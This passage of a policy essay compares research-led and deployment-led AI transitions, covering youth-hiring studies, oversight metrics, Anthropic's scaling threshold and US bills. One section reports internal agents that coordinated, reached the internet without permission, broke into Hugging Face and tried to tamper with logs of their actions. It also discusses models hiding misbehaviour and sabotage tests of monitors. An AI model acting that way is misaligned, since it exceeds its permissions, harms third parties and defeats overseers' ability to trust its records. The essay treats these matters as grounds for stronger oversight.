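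The report names AI as a possible cause, but the timing suggests it can't explain the whole decline. In April 2023, GPT-4 was a month old and AI agents could do very little office work unaided. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and many technology firms were reversing the rapid hiring of the pandemic. A comparison with an old trend can't separate these causes.

*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers in less exposed jobs. This is better evidence for AI's influence, because a general slowdown should affect both groups. But higher interest rates may have hit software firms harder than hospitals, and software jobs are among the most exposed. The gap can also overstate job losses, because a graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer lowers employment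 in one group and raises it in the other.

The French pattern is similar but milder. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Banque de France reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the total number of people employed has not discernibly fallen. Firms may be using AI for the simple tasks they used to give to beginners, while experienced staff keep their jobs. They may also be waiting to see what AI can do before offering permanent contracts.

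According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Hypothetically, if youth hiring fell by 12% in exposed jobs and by 10% in the others, someone who looked only at the exposed jobs might blame AI for the whole 12%, but the comparison would support attributing only about 2 percentage points to AI.

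AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some jobs exposed to it, at least in the United States. The evidence doesn't support the claim that AI has already displaced workers on a large scale.

### Scoring the 2025 forecast

In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett predicted that several waves of disruptive automation would come before any explosive progress in the economy, medicine or technology. They expected most people to notice the disruption, for example because many workers would lose their jobs.

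The events of 2026 can be read as evidence against Erdil and Barnett. AI research at Anthropic has sped up and AI has solved many famous problems in mathematics, while most labour markets look much the same. Rijo reports that Anthropic wrote in its November filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If that acceleration compounds, there may be little time for the years or decades of disruption that Erdil and Barnett expect to come first.

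The way jobs are disappearing also fits their forecast poorly. When a firm leaves a vacancy unfilled, the person who would have got the job never learns that AI took it. Automation could therefore spread quite far without the visible shock they predicted.

The other reading is that the prediction has not yet been tested, because the effects that waves of automation were supposed to precede have not happened. Making models improve twice as fast inside an AI company has not cured a disease or doubled anyone's income. Economic growth is not explosive, people still direct most research, and a proof in complexity theory is not yet a technology.

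Those waves could also still arrive in time. The best score on the Remote Labor Index reached 41% only in November, and firms need more than a month to reorganise their work. The employment studies mostly reflect what much weaker systems could do. Epoch AI estimates that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on leading models at once, and the upper figure is about the size of the American workforce. The estimate covers potential supply rather than predicted use, but it shows that a chip shortage need not prevent large-scale automation.

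The second reading is correct about the forecast as Erdil and Barnett worded it. But in the same essay they made the stronger claim that science and technology would accelerate greatly only once AI had mastered the messy demands of real-world work. Mathematics accelerated before that happened, and AI research seems to be doing the same. They also argued that years of better programming tools had brought research only marginal gains, but METR's findings make this a much weaker reason to expect bottlenecks.

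| Claim in the 2025 essay | Evidence by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies will earn most of their revenue outside research | Businesses and consumers pay mainly for coding, office work and chatbots | Right so far |
| More computing power will drive AI progress more than research does | Computing power has grown quickly, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the recent acceleration | Mixed |
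| Science will speed up greatly only after AI masters messy work | Mathematics and AI research sped up first | Wrong for mathematics, probably wrong for AI research |
| Disruptive automation will come before explosive progress | Neither has happened | Undecided |

The undecided claim would be wrong if, for example, automated research produced a rapid series of cures, or annual growth passed 10%, while employment was still roughly what it is now. It would be right if AI displaced millions of office workers before such progress came. If both happened within a year or two of each other, the order would matter much less than Erdil and Barnett supposed.

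## Choosing safety and governance priorities under each view

How much warning governments get depends on whether automated research or broad deployment comes first. If research comes first, the most dangerous AI systems may operate inside a few companies for months before the public sees them, and progress may speed up in the meantime. If deployment comes first, the harm appears more slowly and across millions of workplaces, so voters can react before the largest effects arrive.

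### When the danger grows inside a company

In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests that each agent was supposed to complete alone. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident to illustrate how people could lose control of AI systems. The agents were not working for customers, so a law that covers only released products would not have applied to them.

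Faster research makes such failures harder to handle. Ord notes that AI may speed up the development of new capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, society's response or discussion within the company. Safety research may lag partly because its results are harder to measure. An engineer can see at once whether a model trains faster, but a model that hides its misbehaviour can look safer than it is.

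The first priority under the research-centred view is therefore to find out what is happening inside the companies. The second is to have ways of slowing or containing automated research, such as running it on isolated networks or pausing particular jobs in a data centre. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic staff, recommend that governments consider both. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

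### Measuring how much of the research AI does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. It focuses especially on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much human oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and free people to check results, or widen it by producing more work than people can review.

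Suppose a company's AI systems make 1,000 changes to its code each week, of which 2% are faulty. Staff review all of them and catch 80% of the faults, so four get through. A year later the systems make 8,000 changes a week and only 1% are faulty, but staff have time to review just 2,000. They still catch 80% of the faults in the changes they review, which is 16 of the 80 total. The other 64 get through, 16 times as many as before, even though the fault rate has halved.

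One of the proposed measures would reveal this problem. It tracks the share of AI-made work that turns out to be defective, broken down by how closely people had checked it. It is also among the most laborious for companies to collect. Others are much easier:

- the number of researchers
- the share of research spending that goes to computing power
- the division of computing power between different research activities
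- a list of actions that AI systems may take without human approval

Companies could also test their monitoring by instructing an AI system to sabotage an experiment and recording how often the monitoring catches it. This doesn't show whether an AI system would attempt sabotage without being told to.

Much of this information is commercially sensitive, so the paper suggests that governments collect some of it confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Outsiders can already estimate staff numbers and chip use from public sources.

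*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that such measures lag behind events and that the proposal gives no clear point at which automation becomes excessive. This is a serious weakness if a regulator must decide whether to intervene. But nobody can choose a sensible limit without collecting data, and voluntary disclosure has left large gaps, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show. According to the later paper by Chan and colleagues, existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report.

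Better reporting would also help settle the dispute between the two views. If companies had to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, outsiders could estimate whether a shortage of experiments was slowing the feedback loop.

### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, includes a threshold for automated research. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also reaches it if AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without such help. In this second case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

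Doubling progress means fitting two years of improvement into one, which is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, so their combined growth is 9-fold and doubled progress would make it about 81-fold. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, as much as it normally does in three years. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably fall well short of that.

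Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress.

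Counting expected progress is sensible because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has finished. Anthropic acknowledges that it has previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although it agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of that time were low. The drawback of counting expected progress is that outsiders can't check a decision based on forecasts they haven't seen.

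Anthropic doesn't have to stop when it crosses the threshold. It plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, carry out ambitious security research, test its models for dangerous tendencies and publish reports that outsiders review. It recommends stricter standards for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. An earlier version of the policy required the company to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

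Anthropic gave up that pledge in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. The argument is reasonable for any one company, but every company can make it, so voluntary thresholds are unlikely to slow the industry. They are more useful as a warning to governments, which can bind all the companies.

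### Stolen models and powerful insiders

Protecting model weights is more urgent if AI's transformative effects come mainly from automated research. A thief with enough chips could use stolen weights to run an automated research team without paying to train the model, and could then use that team to develop the next one.

Anthropic recommends that companies past its threshold have security roughly at level 4 of RAND's five-level scale, which should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. It also recommends that these companies be able to make a strong case that no employee, including the chief executive, could use their AI to cause a catastrophe. That would require separate access rights, monitoring and rules for internal tools, which often have fewer restrictions than public products.

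Company leaders need the cooperation of many skilled people, and automation could weaken this check on their power. If a few executives and thousands of AI agents can do the research, employees have less power to refuse. Company charters may not be a strong substitute. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the founders can largely control the company indefinitely, and together with employees they can overrule the trust that is meant to oversee it.

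Governments need similar limits because, if AI takes over important state functions, a leader may need fewer officials to cooperate in an abuse of power. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI systems to follow the law, publishing key information about them, and giving courts, legislatures and citizens capable AI of their own. A government could take most of these steps before anyone knows whether AI's effects will come mainly from automated research or from deployment, but they become more urgent if one group might gain a large lead within months.

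### What 25 AI researchers expected

The case for these measures is weaker if companies release their best research systems quickly. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about this and related questions for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

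Of the 25 researchers, 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason was that it would make other risks arrive sooner. Many also feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

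The paper's summary reports that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves. In the detailed results, however, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such systems internal, and a fifth expected public release. Those who expected internal use pointed out that selling a research system helps competitors and uses up scarce chips. One suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. Others replied that companies need revenue to satisfy investors. So far, companies have sold capable models while using stronger ones themselves.

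Participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the real danger, and a vague one is hard to enforce. Almost all participants supported measures to increase transparency.

The study is better evidence of which arguments researchers find persuasive than of how common each opinion is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten came through referrals and personal contacts. One author coded the interviews, with help from Claude in classifying some answers. The interviews took place before METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

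### When the harm spreads through the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a policy for the slower case in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades because organisations and laws take time to change. They mainly recommend resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, email filters can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI model wrote it, so better filters can help even if criminals have a capable model.

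Erdil and Barnett also emphasise deployment, but they expect much faster eventual growth than Narayanan and Kapoor do. In "The future of AI is already written", an essay for Mechanize, they and Besiroglu argue that the full automation of work is inevitable and desirable. If their forecast is right, governments will need ways to support displaced workers sooner and on a larger scale than Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would require.

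Automation could reduce tax revenue by shifting income from workers to owners of capital, because many governments tax wages more heavily than capital income. Suppose a country has an output of 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to owners of capital. If it taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, it collects 18 + 6 = 24. If automation cuts the wage share to 40% while output stays the same, revenue falls to 12 + 9 = 21, just as more people need support. Output would have to grow by about 14% to restore the lost revenue. The government could instead tax capital or consumption more heavily, but new taxes can take years to design and pass.

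American unemployment insurance mainly covers people who lose a job, so it does little for a graduate who can't find a first one. Retraining, wage subsidies or broader income support would reach more beginners if AI continues to affect them mostly by reducing hiring.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm that regulators haven't foreseen. If an AI bookkeeping service makes costly mistakes, its customers can sue the developer or the firm using the system for their losses. This works well for frequent, traceable harms but badly for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected liability is at most $5 billion.

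Reporting incidents is useful even when nobody sues. A hospital that reports a dangerous mistake by an AI system may help other hospitals avoid it, just as airlines learn from each other's near misses. Sector regulators can then set rules for particular uses, since a model that poses little danger when drafting advertisements may be very dangerous when recommending drug doses. But a medical regulator has no authority over automated AI research, and its rules may take longer to write than a research-led acceleration would last.

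### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals for regulating advanced AI in the United States as of 4 December. The proposals differ in how much they would regulate inside AI companies, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

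Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. It relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and contains no binding federal safety standards. Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the original bipartisan version, introduced in July. It would have required the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents, under uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

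Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would again do the checking. This could keep a dangerous product off the market, but it would do little about a model that a company uses only for its own research.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, goes furthest in regulating internal research. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external use. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The act would also cover use after release by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people.

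SAFE AI is therefore the best match for the research-centred view, and its liability rules would also be useful under the deployment-centred view. But its timetable is too slow for a fast acceleration. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If AI progress stays at twice its old pace, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before.

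None of the three proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Measures that are useful under both views

Policymakers need to address automated research and broad deployment at the same time, without waiting to settle either one first. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accordingly proposes one framework for the safety of advanced AI and another for workers and the economy. Some measures serve both purposes.

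| Measure | If research leads | If deployment leads | Worth having under both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on internal AI use and research automation | Essential for early warning | Shows which jobs AI may soon be able to do | Yes |
| Security of model weights | Keeps rivals and criminals from stealing an automated research team | Protects products and limits misuse | Yes |
| Checks on company insiders and government AI | Urgent, because a lead could grow quickly | Useful as institutions come to depend on AI | Yes |
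| Incident reporting | Reveals loss of control inside companies | Helps users avoid repeated failures | Yes, if it covers internal use |
| Resilience against cyber and biological attacks | Very useful, but needs preparation in advance | Very useful, and can improve with experience | Yes |
| Liability | Weak against catastrophes | Strong for common, traceable harms | Yes, but not by itself |
| Plans for income support and taxes | Needed if automated research then automates other work | Needed throughout | Yes, with payments linked to job losses |
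| Sector regulation | Mostly too slow | Central | Mainly if deployment leads |
| Limits on the pace of automated research | Could buy time | Could delay benefits for little gain | Mainly if research leads |
| Wide access to the most capable models | Could spread dangerous abilities | Encourages competition and helps defenders | Depends on the view |

Resilience is valuable under both views, but the timing differs. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. Even if most of the change comes from research, defence still depends on preparing factories and clinics in advance.

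The conflict in the last row of the table is the hardest to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor support competition and open models, whose weights anyone can download, because they don't want society to depend on a few companies. Someone who expects automated research to produce dangerous abilities quickly would restrict access to the strongest models, since nobody can recall weights after their release. As a compromise, a developer could keep a model's weights secret but give early access to defenders, including hospitals and the people who maintain important software. This would help with security but do less to reduce the developer's power.

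### The cost of preparing for the wrong view

Even someone who thinks AI's transformative effects will probably come mainly from broad deployment may want to prepare for automated research first. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion deserves urgent attention despite great uncertainty, because the stakes are extreme and governments may have little time to act once it begins. In a slower transition, governments could notice and correct mistakes.

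The calculation below illustrates this argument. The losses in it are invented and include both the harm from AI and the cost of preparing.

| Main preparation | Cost if research leads quickly | Cost if deployment leads slowly |
|---|---|---|
| For fast, research-led change | 60 | 20 |
| For slow, deployment-led change | 100 | 10 |

Preparing for the wrong case costs an extra 40 if research leads but only 10 if deployment leads. With a probability *p* that research leads, preparing for research is better on average when

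40*p* > 10(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above 20%. One could therefore think deployment four times as likely and still be indifferent between the two. At a probability of 30%, preparing for research would be clearly better.

The calculation assumes that the preparation works. If it reduced the loss from a research-led explosion only from 100 to 95, preparing for one would be worthwhile only if its probability exceeded two thirds. The calculation also assumes that preparing for research does little damage if deployment leads. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this, arguing that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies, could concentrate power and make society less resilient. If such measures raised the loss in the deployment-led case from 20 to 50, preparing for research would be worthwhile only at a probability above 50%.

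Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities well enough to justify drastic policies, and they prefer measures that work reasonably well across many possible futures. This is a strong argument against an immediate ban on open models, for example, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to report their internal use of AI, because reporting costs little and would reduce the uncertainty they emphasise.

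Mistakes in the other direction can also be hard to reverse. A government that prepared only for automated research might have no workable system of income support if many people lost their jobs. Public anger could then lead to hasty restrictions that neither help workers nor make AI safer. But voters will probably demand action on lost jobs, whereas few will demand better monitoring of research they have never seen. That is a reason to put more of today's limited effort into overseeing internal research than the probability of the automated-research view alone would justify.

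Governments can reduce the harm from choosing the wrong view by preparing strong measures now and using them only if evidence shows they are needed. They could pass emergency powers laws, train inspectors and rehearse a pause before limiting any company's research. They could also design wage subsidies that start automatically when employment falls.

Such plans need triggers that work early enough. If the evidence of a doubled pace arrives six months late, a year's worth of progress at the old rate will already have happened. Triggers for automated research should include early signs, such as a sharp rise in the computing power companies give their own AI agents. Early triggers will sometimes cause false alarms, so the first response should be minor and reversible, such as an inspection or a short delay before a company uses a new model for its own research.
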